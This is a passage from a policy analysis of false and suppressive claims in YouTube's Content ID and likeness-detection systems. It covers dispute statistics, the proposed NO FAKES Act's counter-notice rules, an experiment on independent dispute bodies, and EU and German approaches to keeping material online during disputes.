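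In the older systems, the closest equivalent to an AI system refusing to generate an output is the list of addresses that Google has never shown. In both cases, a claimant blocks something before the public can see it, and the people affected are unlikely to notice. Publishers can justify this for a pirate library that changes its address every week. It would be harder to justify for a minister's registered face, because a future video of the minister might be satire or a true report.

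Applying the 2013 rate of 4.2% to 2025 would give about 210 million wrong targets, but the rate may have changed since then. Link-Busters concentrates on a narrow set of pirate libraries, which lowers the risk of mistakes, and TorrentFreak considers its record good. Other senders still report Wikipedia entries, dictionaries and government websites by mistake. Google is typically good at catching these errors when the targeted site is well known, so people who run small sites are the most exposed to wrong requests.

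### What likeness claims reward

YouTube gives uploaders fewer ways to respond to a likeness claim than to a Content ID claim. They can only accept or dispute a likeness claim, according to PPC Land, but with a Content ID claim they can also cut the claimed part or share the revenue. A likeness claim can block the video completely, and no money changes hands.

Theft like MediaMuv's is therefore very unlikely in the current system. That could change if YouTube lets people earn money from videos that use their likeness, which it was considering, as Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* reported in March 2026. Honest performers would have good reason to want this, but it would also make false entries profitable.

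Suppression is the more likely abuse, and it would look different from the Lumen cases. Eliminalia needed fake newspapers and fake journalists because its clients did not own the articles they wanted removed. A minister does have a claim to her own face, so her office could register her honestly, sign its claims and still file them against satire that the rules protect. An agency like Eliminalia could file such claims openly with a signed mandate from its client, since YouTube accepts claims from representatives. YouTube plans to show uploaders who filed a claim as well as whose likeness it concerns, which would at least reveal the agency's role.

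A claimant can also lie about how a video was made. Suppose a guest films the real minister insulting a colleague at a dinner and posts the recording. The software correctly matches her face, and her office then claims the recording is a deepfake. Like the sender of a backdated copy, her office would be lying about where the material came from, and checking her identity would not expose the lie. YouTube evidently expects some disputes of this kind, since in August 2026 it announced a category for uploaders who say a claimed video is authentic.

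Two further rules strengthen the claimant's position. A video can face a likeness claim even if it is labelled as AI-made or set to private, so the sofa sketch could attract a claim while the comedian was still showing it to friends. Disregarding labels makes sense for fraud, because a label on a fake investment advertisement does not make up for using someone's face without permission. For satire, it rules out a milder remedy. A prominent label would address most of the minister's concern if she fears that viewers will mistake the sketch for real footage, but it would not help her office if the aim is to keep the sketch offline until polling day. An operator that offered only a label for apparent satire would therefore give people little reason to file suppressive claims, while still helping honest claimants.

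### Few removal requests so far

YouTube's own experience does not yet show this kind of abuse. In March 2026 the company told journalists that creators had asked it to remove relatively few of the videos the tool had found over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, described most of them as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". A month later YouTube still described the number of removals as "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026).

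People who could have complained about nearly every use of their faces mostly chose not to, which is evidence against a prediction of mass abuse. The manual request probably helps keep complaints down, since a creator has to look at each match and decide whether a complaint is worth the trouble. A flood of claims like the one at Google Search would need software that files claims as well as finding matches.

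But the statement included no figures, and even if there are few requests, a high proportion of them could be bad. It also describes people who make their living on YouTube. A fan's AI clip is often good publicity for them, and a reputation for removing fans' work would hurt them, whereas a minister gains nothing from a popular sketch about a sofa. YouTube began its pilot with officials, candidates and journalists in the same month that it made the statement, so their behaviour can hardly have affected it.

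YouTube has since allowed more people to make claims. In April it opened the tool to celebrities without their own channels, with support from the agencies CAA, UTA and WME and the management firm Untitled. In May it opened the tool to all eligible adults.

Agencies could matter more than the number of registered faces, judging by what happened with copyright notices. Between 2002 and 2005, rights holders or their own lawyers sent 98.5% of the notices about Google's services. In the 2013 sample, agents sent 91.8% of the requests, most of them automatically. An agency that represents hundreds of actors has staff to review matches every day, and may want to show clients how many videos it has removed.

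Suppressive claims will probably remain a small share of all likeness claims while YouTube's staff review each request. Even if the total is low, they are likely to cluster around elections, scandals and a few determined claimants, just as the backdated notices clustered around 30 senders. YouTube could test this prediction by publishing how many requests came from officials and candidates, and how many of those it refused because the videos were parody or genuine footage.

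## Why few wrong claims are appealed

A wrong claim usually stands unless the uploader objects, and uploaders rarely do. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, according to TorrentFreak. Uploaders won about two-thirds of those disputes. YouTube can cite the low dispute rate as a sign that the system is nearly always right, and critics can cite the uploaders' success rate in reply, but neither figure includes people who thought a claim was wrong and didn't dispute it.

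### The path of a Content ID dispute

Suppose the comedian plays a few bars of a hit song in the sofa sketch, and Content ID blocks the video on behalf of a record label. The comedian believes the clip is fair use because the joke depends on the minister singing along badly.

To dispute the claim, the comedian chooses a reason, such as fair use or a licence, and writes a short explanation. The label, not YouTube, then has 30 days to release or uphold the claim. If it does neither, the claim expires.

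If the label upholds the claim, the comedian can appeal, and the label then has seven days to respond. To keep the video down after an appeal, the label has to send a formal removal request under the DMCA, which puts a copyright strike on the comedian's channel. The label can also schedule the request for seven days later, and the comedian can avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal in that time. When a claim blocks a video, YouTube lets the uploader skip the 30-day stage and appeal at once, which saves a month but also means any strike comes sooner.

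The comedian can answer a removal request with a counter-notice, and YouTube then restores the video unless the label shows within 10 US business days that it has gone to court.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Software, following the owner's policy | None | 2,502,941,368 claims |
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | 12,840,608 disputes; 67.4% ended in the uploader's favour |
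| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | Uploaders won 75% |
| Counter-notice | The claimant, by suing or not | 10 business days | 10,698 claims got this far |
| Lawsuit | A judge | Set by the court | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 claims |

No neutral party rules on a dispute until it reaches a judge, and at most 106 of the 2.5 billion claims did. In the other cases at the last stage, the claimant let the video return. Some of those claims may still have been valid, because a lawsuit can cost far more than a video is worth and an owner with a good claim may give up.

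### What the dispute figures can show

In 2025, uploaders successfully disputed about 8.66 million claims, or 67.42% of the 12,840,608 they disputed and 0.35% of all claims. The 8.66 million would equal the number of wrong claims only if every wronged uploader had filed a dispute and every successful dispute had been justified.

The low dispute rate could mean that few claims are wrong, or that most wronged uploaders don't bother to dispute them. The first explanation has some support, since most claims concern recent commercial music, which Content ID identifies well. But an overall rate can hide categories with many errors, such as the free classical recordings in the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues.

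The two-thirds success rate for disputes can't be applied to all claims, because people choose which claims to dispute. Someone who holds a licence for the music has a good reason to object, while someone who uploaded a whole film usually doesn't. Applying the rate to every claim would mean that about 1.7 billion were wrong in 2025, which is not believable. A high success rate among people with strong cases shows that real errors exist, but not how common they are.

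The share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute links the two readings. If each successful dispute exposed one wrong claim, the total number of wrong claims would be 8.66 million divided by that share.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8.66 million | 0.35% |
| Half | 17.3 million | 0.69% |
| One in ten | 86.6 million | 3.5% |
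| One in fifty | 433 million | 17% |

YouTube's dispute figures are consistent with every row of this table because they include no information about the accuracy of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims. The bottom row is hard to reconcile with how well Content ID recognises commercial tracks. The top row would require people who don't know or care about the rules to object as reliably as professionals with lawyers. An error rate between half a per cent and a few per cent seems plausible, but that is a guess. The audit tested whether Content ID found the right work and owner, not whether the uploader had a licence or a fair-use defence.

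Even the 8.66 million is uncertain, because YouTube counts a dispute as resolved in the uploader's favour if the claimant doesn't respond in time. A label that owned the song but was too busy to answer is counted as having lost. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, reports that over 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour, but Google doesn't separate the claims that lapsed from the ones that claimants released.

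Claimants also reject some valid disputes. They rejected about 4.2 million disputes in 2025, and they were judging objections to their own claims. Uploaders who appealed won three times in four, which suggests that claimants had rejected many sound objections. But TorrentFreak doesn't give the number of appeals, and uploaders can also win because a claimant lets the appeal lapse. The 67.4% is best understood as the rate at which claimants gave way, for whatever reason. It has been fairly steady, at 70% in 2024 and above 65% in late 2023.

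Uploaders appealed 9.9% of removals made through YouTube's open removal form in 2025, about 19 times the rate for Content ID. The gap probably exists partly because anyone can use the form, and false ownership claims are much more common there. Uploaders also have more to lose from a removal, which takes down the whole video and brings a strike. In over 90% of Content ID claims, owners chose to leave the video online and take the advertising revenue.

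### Why uploaders stay silent

YouTube counts disputes but doesn't record why people decide not to file them, so the weight of each deterrent has to be inferred. The simplest reason is that many claims cost the uploader nothing. A channel outside the YouTube Partner Program earns no advertising money, so a family with such a channel loses nothing when a claim diverts the revenue from its holiday video. Filing a dispute would take them half an hour. Leaving these claims undisputed doesn't harm the uploader, but schemes like MediaMuv's depend on it.

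Fear of strikes most affects people who make a living from their channels. A dispute brings no strike, but each further step makes one more likely. An uploader who fought claims on three videos to the end could lose the channel before a judge had looked at any of them. Because withdrawing an appeal carries no penalty and continuing puts years of work at risk, someone who is 90% sure of being right may sensibly give in.

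Some uploaders don't appeal because a counter-notice gives the claimant their name and address. That is a serious risk for an anonymous critic of a violent or litigious person, as the Cxlvxn case suggests. But exposure can't explain the low dispute rate for Content ID, because an uploader reveals an address only at the last stage. People also appealed removals requested through the open form far more often than they disputed Content ID claims, although a counter-notice always requires those details. Fear of exposure probably deters a small group of uploaders whose videos are unusually likely to matter to the public.

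An objection that would otherwise succeed can fail because the process takes too long. If the label uses all its time, the full path takes about seven weeks, and the shortcut for blocked videos takes about three. If the comedian posts the sketch two weeks before polling day, even the shortcut can end after the vote. YouTube holds the advertising revenue from a disputed video until the dispute ends, so the uploader can still receive the money, but a topical joke will have lost its audience by then.

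Uploaders also have to know that the claim is wrong. A pianist who posts a Bach suite needs to know that the composition is out of copyright and that the claimant's recording is a different performance. Fair use is harder to judge, because US courts weigh several factors case by case and lawyers often disagree about the result. A person who loses in court can owe up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Very few claimants sue, but an uploader reading that figure for the first time has no easy way to know that.

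### Disputing a claim on a face

Likeness claims on YouTube carry no strikes, which removes one of these deterrents. But delay hurts uploaders more because they can't keep a blocked video online by giving up its revenue. On 19 August 2026, YouTube announced four categories for uploaders who think a likeness claim is wrong. The table shows the categories, as listed by PPC Land, with cases they would fit.

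| Category | What the uploader has to show | Example | Difficulty of judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Consent | Documented, verified permission from the person | The minister's office commissioned a Welsh dub of her speech | Low, if the document is genuine and covers this video |
| Parody, Satire, or Public Interest | Comic, critical or newsworthy use | The sofa sketch; a news report about a fake advertisement | High, because it depends on purpose and context |
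| Content Not Altered or Made with AI | An authentic, unedited recording | A guest's recording of the real minister at a dinner | High, because a missing AI watermark proves little |
| Claimed Content Doesn't Appear | The person's face or voice isn't in the video | A lookalike | Moderate; relatives and impressionists are the hard cases |

The four categories leave gaps. If a guest trims the dinner recording and adds subtitles, the video is authentic but no longer unedited, and it is unclear whether the third category covers it. None of them fits an uploader who believes the claimant has no authority to act for the person shown. If a former agent files a claim against an obvious deepfake, the uploader can't truthfully choose any category.

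YouTube has disclosed little about what happens after an uploader picks a category. According to PPC Land, YouTube announced the categories without giving a launch date, the countries covered or a deadline for decisions. YouTube also did not say whether a person reviews every dispute or whether different teams handle different categories, and it gave no success rate. In November 2025, before these categories existed, creators complained that YouTube was rejecting appeals within minutes.

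A deadline matters more for likeness disputes than for Content ID disputes. An uploader who disputes a music claim in Content ID knows that the video will be released if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. If a likeness dispute has no time limit, a comedian can't tell whether waiting is worthwhile. Several people can also claim the same video, so a sketch that depicts the whole cabinet could need several successful disputes before anyone could watch it.

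YouTube staff review likeness requests before acting on them, which should stop some wrong claims before any uploader has to object. But an uploader who disputes a successful claim may be asking the company to reverse its own decision, and a reviewer who has already decided that a video isn't parody is unlikely to change their mind when the uploader argues that it is.

Uploaders will probably dispute a larger share of likeness claims than the 0.51% disputed under Content ID, because a blocked video gives them more reason to object and they don't risk a strike. This prediction is moderately firm, but how many of the wrong claims they will dispute is much less certain. Satirists, reporters and others whose work depends on speed have the strongest cases and the least to gain from winning slowly. If YouTube publishes only the dispute rate, a low figure will be as hard to interpret as it is for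 Content ID.

### The NO FAKES Act

YouTube's categories are company policy, and the company can change them. The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would set rules for likeness notices in US federal law. The version introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June and reported an amended text of S. 4591, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

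The bill would give everyone a property right over digital replicas of their voice and face, and a right to sue people who publish such replicas without permission. Platforms that host users' uploads could avoid liability by removing a replica as soon as feasible after a proper notice. They would also have to use a digital fingerprint to find and remove later uploads of the same material. The fingerprint has to identify a particular piece of material, so platforms would not have to search for the minister's face. But if the minister's office got the sofa sketch removed, the platform would also have to remove identical copies that other people posted later.

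The bill excludes replicas used in genuine news, commentary, criticism, satire or parody, as long as the use is "consistent with the public interest". It also excludes fleeting uses and documentaries that aren't presented as authentic footage. None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit material. A claimant must state a good-faith belief that no exclusion applies. On paper, the law would therefore protect the sketch.

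The procedure gives it much less protection. The bill gives uploaders a counter-notice modelled on the one in copyright law, but with several changes that favour the claimant.

| Step | Copyright notices under the DMCA | NO FAKES Act, as reported in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's signature | Physical or electronic | Physical or electronic |
| Uploader's signature | Physical or electronic | Physical, witnessed in person by a notary |
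| Uploader's contact details | Go to the claimant | Go to the claimant |
| Return of the material | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant sues | If the platform chooses, after at least 14 days, unless the claimant sues |
| Penalty for a knowingly false notice | Damages and legal costs | $25,000, or damages and legal costs if higher |
| Identifying an uploader | Subpoena from a court clerk | Subpoena from a court clerk |

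The minister's office could email its notice with a typed signature. If the minister sent it herself, she wouldn't have to swear to anything, and a representative would swear only to having her authority. The comedian would have to print the counter-notice, sign it in front of a notary and briefly explain why the sketch counts as satire, in addition to the sworn statement and consent to a US court's jurisdiction that copyright law already requires. The counter-notice would have to include an address, telephone number and email address, and the platform would pass a copy to the minister's office.

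Even a perfect counter-notice would not guarantee that the platform restored the sketch. The duty to restore applies only if the platform receives a counter-notice and "opts to replace" the material. A platform that restores the sketch must wait at least 14 days, and the bill sets no maximum. Under the DMCA, a host that ignores a valid counter-notice loses its statutory protection against a suit by the uploader. The bill has no matching incentive, so a cautious platform could leave every claimed video down and keep its protection against the claimant.

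A platform that wanted to defend the sketch would have limited protection. If it left a replica up after a notice and later lost in court, it would owe at least $25,000 per work, or up to $750,000 if it had made no good-faith effort to follow the procedure. A separate rule limits damages to the actual loss if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. That rule would help with a lookalike or a genuine recording, but not with the sketch, which is plainly a digital replica and is lawful only because it is satire.

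The bill's penalty for false notices is stronger than copyright law's. A claimant who knowingly misrepresents that a video is an unauthorised replica, or that no exclusion applies, owes at least $25,000 to the injured uploader or platform. Failing to consider either question in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. An agency that sent thousands of automatic notices without checking for satire would risk this penalty.

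But the same $25,000 applies to careless counter-notices, and it is a much heavier burden for a comedian than for a ministry or a film studio. The rules on legal costs also favour claimants, because a claimant who wins recovers reasonable attorney's fees, while an uploader who wins recovers them only if the claimant sued in bad faith. The bill protects people who unknowingly repost a replica, provided they remove it promptly once they find out. That is fair to honest reposters, but it gives them another reason to accept a doubtful claim.

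The subpoena would expose even uploaders who never file a counter-notice. A claimant would give a court clerk a copy of the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that the information will be used only to protect rights under the Act. If the papers are in order, the clerk must sign promptly, and the platform must then hand over what it knows about the uploader's identity. No judge has to consider whether the video is satire, and the section does not require anyone to warn the uploader first. Copyright law has offered a similar subpoena since 1998. Extending it to likeness matters because critics, as well as fraudsters, make fakes of powerful people.

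These rules sensibly guard against fraud. Under copyright-style rules, a fraudster who used the minister's face to sell a cryptocurrency could send a counter-notice under an invented name, and the advertisement might be back two weeks later. Requiring a notary would make that much harder, and the platform would be free to keep the advertisement down. The victim also can't sue someone who remains anonymous. But the bill applies the same requirements to the comedian, who has a reputation and a home address to protect, as to the fraudster, who will open another account.

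The bill would also create an opt-in registry for the voices and likenesses of dead people. A person's right to their voice and likeness would last 10 years after death. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years. To renew, they would file a notice with the Register of Copyrights and swear that they had recently made authorised public use of the voice or likeness. The Register would publish the entries online. Renewal dates and a public list are safeguards that Content ID lacks. The bill has no procedure for a rival heir to contest an entry, though the Register might add one by regulation.

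### Supporters, critics and the Senate floor

*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the bill as protecting ordinary people as well as artists from scammers and online predators. Its main sponsors are Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware. Its backers include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). Technology firms have a reason to support the bill because it shields general-purpose AI tools from liability for what users publish with them. Only products that are designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people without permission, or that have little other commercial use, would lose that shield.

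The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the EFF in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of addressing the privacy harms of AI replicas. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, had opposed the 2025 version as a threat to free expression. The counter-notice and the satire exclusion respond to part of this criticism but don't resolve it, because a platform that never has to restore anything may never have to decide whether a video is satire.

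The EFF also warns that the bill could hurt performers by letting a studio or label control their likeness under a licence, Complete Music Update (2026) reports. The bill limits a living adult's licence to 10 years and requires a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The committee's text also requires the person to sign the licence themselves, whereas the May version accepted a representative's signature. The EFF thinks these restrictions are not enough. The risk also matters for disputes, because a company with such a licence could file notices against videos the performer doesn't mind.

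Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted for the bill in committee in June but questioned whether it protected parody well enough. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico. He gave the AI-made pictures that President Trump shares and the satirical site The Onion as examples of what the law might cover. Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech, and Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

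Cruz offered to work with Blackburn but objected again on 17 November. His objections block only the fast route, so the Senate could still hold an ordinary vote. But if both chambers have not passed the bill when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time. Cruz's concern about satire is consistent with the text, but changing the definition of satire would help the comedian less than a duty to restore the video.

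In the September debate, Cruz pointed to his TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only major AI-related bill to become law in this Congress. President Trump signed it in May 2025. *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (The Texas Tribune, 2025) reports that the Act makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. Platforms have 48 hours after a victim's notice, according to Capitol Releases. The Act gives uploaders no counter-notice, and it protects platforms that remove material in good faith even if the material turns out to be lawful. An uploader who objects can therefore rely only on the platform's own appeals process. This limit is easier to defend for intimate images than for political sketches, because even a short delay in removal can do a victim lasting harm and few lawful videos resemble the ones the Act targets.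 Consensual adult work and news reports about abuse can resemble them, however, and the Act itself sets no penalty for a false notice against such material.

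## Dispute designs that reduce false claims

A false claim benefits the claimant for as long as it stands. The claimant loses something only if the uploader objects, wins, and gets the claimant punished, which rarely happens. Lawmakers and platforms have tried several ways to change this. Outside reviewers can overturn more wrong claims. Keeping the material online during a dispute, or holding back its earnings, reduces what a claimant gains from a false claim, and fines and suspensions increase the penalty. An operator can also let most claimants see their matches without letting them block anything.

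### An experiment on outside review

The claimant decides the uploader's first objection to a Content ID claim, and YouTube decides likeness requests. Neither has much reason to side with the uploader. The legal scholar Martin Husovec proposed letting uploaders appeal removals to an independent dispute body and charging the platform for each case it lost. Fiala and Husovec tested the idea on 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands (*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, 2022).

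The students played in pairs, and their instructions did not mention videos or copyright. One student, in the role of the platform, had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a solution. A yes stood for removing a video, and a no stood for keeping it. The other student, in the role of the uploader, could study the same maze for 30 seconds. Half the mazes had solutions, and these stood for videos that deserved removal.

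Each player in the game began a round with 10 tokens. Removing a video took 4 tokens from the uploader, whether the removal was right or wrong, and cost the platform nothing. Each video the platform wrongly kept gave it an extra 10% risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds. The uploader could pay 2 tokens to object, but the game discarded three in four objections at random, and the platform could reject the rest.

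Everyone played 15 rounds under these rules. For the next 15 rounds, 72 students continued as before and 76 gained access to a dispute body, a computer program that already had the answer to every maze. An uploader whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to take the case there. If the removal was wrong, the platform had to restore the video and pay the uploader 8 tokens. Otherwise, the uploader lost the fee.

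| Last 15 rounds | Without a dispute body | With a dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that wrongly removed a video | 30% | 19% |
| First decisions that wrongly kept a video | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that uploaders objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Uploader's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

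Most of the improvement came from the dispute body's own rulings. Platforms' first decisions became more accurate only on easy mazes, and the change in their overall accuracy could have been due to chance. Uploaders objected much more often once they could appeal a rejected objection. They appealed to the dispute body in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58. Platforms lost about 13% of their earnings, and uploaders gained about as much.

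The rise from 58% to 75% probably overstates the dispute body's effect. In the group without one, the error rate of first decisions rose from 28% to 42% as platforms learned that removing videos was safe. The other group reached the right outcome 70% of the time in its first 15 rounds, before it had a dispute body, so it improved by only five percentage points, which could be chance. The dispute body may mainly have stopped platforms from learning to remove too much. That would still be useful to a new registry whose staff have not yet formed habits.

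Rights holders could object that platforms wrongly kept more videos when there was a dispute body, though the rise from 12% to 18% fell just short of statistical significance. Uploaders have little reason to appeal a decision in their favour, so most of the remaining errors were probably videos that should have come down.

The game also had no player acting as claimant, so it can show whether platforms act on fewer wrong claims, but not whether claimants file fewer of them. Every maze had a right answer that the reviewer knew, whereas two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a depiction of a finance minister returning a sofa is satire.

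### Europe's dispute bodies

The European Commission included a binding version of this scheme in its 2020 draft of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms. Article 21 of the final law lets users take a platform's moderation decision to a certified out-of-court body, but the platform does not have to follow the ruling.

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the fees changed too. The law still allows a nominal fee for users, but none of the eleven certified bodies charges one. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charged would lose cases to the others. Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues say platforms pay whether they win or lose, but Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a body that opened on 8 September 2026, says that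 in its cases platforms pay for decisions against them.

If a platform pays the same fee whether it wins or loses, the fee no longer rewards it for defending only its correct decisions. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of online platforms, argue that the present structure produces many cases instead of better decisions. Platforms can still save money by making fewer mistakes, because fewer users will then complain, but they can also save money by making the procedure hard to find. Fiala and Husovec's experiment can't settle this disagreement because they tested only one fee. But charging the platform when it loses was essential to their proposal, whereas they thought someone else could pay the uploader's fee.

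Users have won most of the decided cases.

| Body or group | Period | Decisions | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, without the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,378 | All, by default |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Not stated | 74% |
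| User Rights, a body in Berlin | 2025 | Not stated | 84.4% |
| All bodies, cases against the largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |

The first two rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), and the third from its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The User Rights figure comes from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights. The last row comes from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports.

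Overturn rates above 80% are a misleading measure of platforms' errors. If a platform doesn't send the disputed material, a dispute body may decide for the user without seeing it. User Rights decided 66% of its cases about restricted content on incomplete information, nearly all of them for the user. The most relevant figure for wrong removals is Appeals Centre Europe's 52% overturn rate in the nearly 600 removal cases where it saw the material. Because users choose which removals to contest, that rate is weak evidence about the removals they didn't contest.

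Platforms often fail to cooperate. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe asked Google, which owns YouTube, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. Platforms also differ in how often they follow rulings. According to Eder and colleagues, TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. User Rights has little reason to understate how often platforms follow its recommendations.

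These bodies are also too slow for the comedian. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, so a sketch posted two weeks before polling day would return long after the vote. Few people use them, either. The largest platforms reported about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. Platforms corrected far more decisions themselves, reversing about 30% of the 165 million that users contested internally over the DSA's first two years (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

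Claimants can use the same procedure. In 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe between April 2025 and March 2026, someone wanted a platform to remove material it had left up. If YouTube kept the sofa sketch up, a minister in the EU could also ask for a review, provided a dispute body accepted the subject. Appeals Centre Europe does not hear copyright or impersonation cases, the two kinds closest to a registry's work, but Impress Dispute Resolutions takes cases about deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

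The Article 21 procedure probably doesn't cover a refusal by an AI generator. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. But Article 21 concerns online platforms, which publish material for their users. When a generator refuses a comedian's prompt, there is no published video to restore.

The EU's rules on out-of-court dispute settlement may change. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that the system works but needs better cooperation. The five problem areas it identified included fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of rulings. On 4 December the Commission asked for evidence on how the whole Digital Services Act is working, including the out-of-court bodies, according to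 The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### Keeping material up during a dispute

Slow outside review would do less harm if the sketch stayed online during the review. Germany adopted a similar rule for copyright in 2021. A 2019 EU directive had made large video and music platforms liable for their users' infringements unless, among other things, they made best efforts to block works that rights holders had identified. Automatic blocking would also catch quotations and parodies, so the German law presumes that some uploads are lawful.

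An upload qualifies if it combines less than half of someone else's work with other material, and either makes only minor use of the work or carries the uploader's statement that the law permits the use, for example as parody. The less-than-half rule doesn't apply to pictures. Minor use means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes for a picture, and it must earn no more than insignificant income.

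The platform publishes a qualifying upload and tells the rights holder, who can complain. A person must decide the complaint within a week, and the upload normally stays online until the decision. As an exception, a trusted rights holder can have the upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and the rights holder declares that it is unlawful and would seriously damage the work's commercial value. Platforms pay authors for the minor uses.

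In Germany, if a comedian plays ten seconds of a hit song under a sketch and earns almost nothing from it, the song's owner cannot have the sketch blocked automatically. A comedian who makes a living from such videos has to mark the sketch as parody to get the same protection. In both cases, the owner has to object and someone has to look at the sketch before it can be blocked. Under Content ID, a block takes effect before anyone looks at the video, and a dispute can last for weeks.

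Record labels and publishers objected that 15 seconds can contain the most popular part of a song, and that the directive has no exemption for short extracts. A dishonest uploader can also call a pirated clip a parody and keep it online for about a week. The law partly addresses this by requiring platforms to withdraw the option from users who repeatedly misuse it. Published figures on how many lawful videos the German rule has kept online are hard to find, so the case for it rests mostly on legal arguments.

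The EU Court of Justice strengthened that argument in April 2022, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19). Poland had asked the court to strike down the directive's blocking duty as a threat to free expression. The court upheld the duty, but only on a narrow reading. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression, even if users can complain afterwards. The law also may not require platforms to block material in advance if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to know that it was unlawful.

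The ruling did not review the German law, but it fits well with automatically blocking only clear cases. Other EU countries implemented the directive differently, and *Copyright Content Moderation in the EU* (Quintais, Mezei and colleagues, 2022) compares their laws.

The length limits would not work for faces, because a fake of the minister endorsing a cryptocurrency can do all its damage in five seconds. The parody statement is more promising. A platform could keep the sofa sketch online with a prominent AI label for up to a week while a person reviewed the minister's claim. Fraudsters would also claim parody, so the rule would need exceptions for paid advertisements, sexual material and videos that ask viewers for money. The platform can usually recognise these without judging whether a video is a parody.

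US law may make this harder. Under the text of the NO FAKES Act that the U.S. Senate printed in June 2026, labelling a video as AI-made is no defence. The bill would also require prompt removal, which would leave little time for a week's review. The committee added a defence for purely coincidental resemblance, but only where the person lacks public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value, and it would not help the comedian, who meant to imitate the minister.

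### Holding the money

When a claimant wants advertising revenue, the platform can hold the money until the dispute ends, as YouTube does. YouTube holds revenue from the day of the claim if the uploader disputes within five days, but otherwise only from the day of the dispute. An uploader who notices a false claim two months late can therefore lose two months' revenue even after winning the dispute.

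Escrow in this form also doesn't cover undisputed claims, which made up most of MediaMuv's income. A longer hold would help more. A platform could hold all revenue claimed under a new entry for six months, along with revenue from claims on videos that were public before the entry existed. MediaMuv's victims were complaining on Google's forums in the company's first year, so a six-month hold would probably have stopped the scheme early if such complaints had triggered a review. This is a prediction from one case, and without the review the hold would only have delayed the first payment.

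A six-month hold on payments would mostly delay honest claimants. Uploaders get fewer than one claim in 250 reversed, so a record label could fairly object to waiting for money that is almost always its own. Limiting the hold to new claimants would answer that objection, but independent musicians, who most need the money, would then wait longest. The operator could shorten the hold for claimants who prove ownership at the start.

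Escrow works only where there is money to hold, so it can't be used for YouTube's current likeness claims. If a false claim takes a video down in the week before an election, escrow can't restore the lost viewing time. If YouTube starts letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness, it should hold disputed revenue in escrow from the first day.

### Penalties

Since 1998, under section 512(f) of US copyright law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a takedown notice or counter-notice must pay the damages it causes, including legal costs. The word "knowingly" makes the rule hard to use, because a sender who didn't check a claim can say they didn't know it was false.

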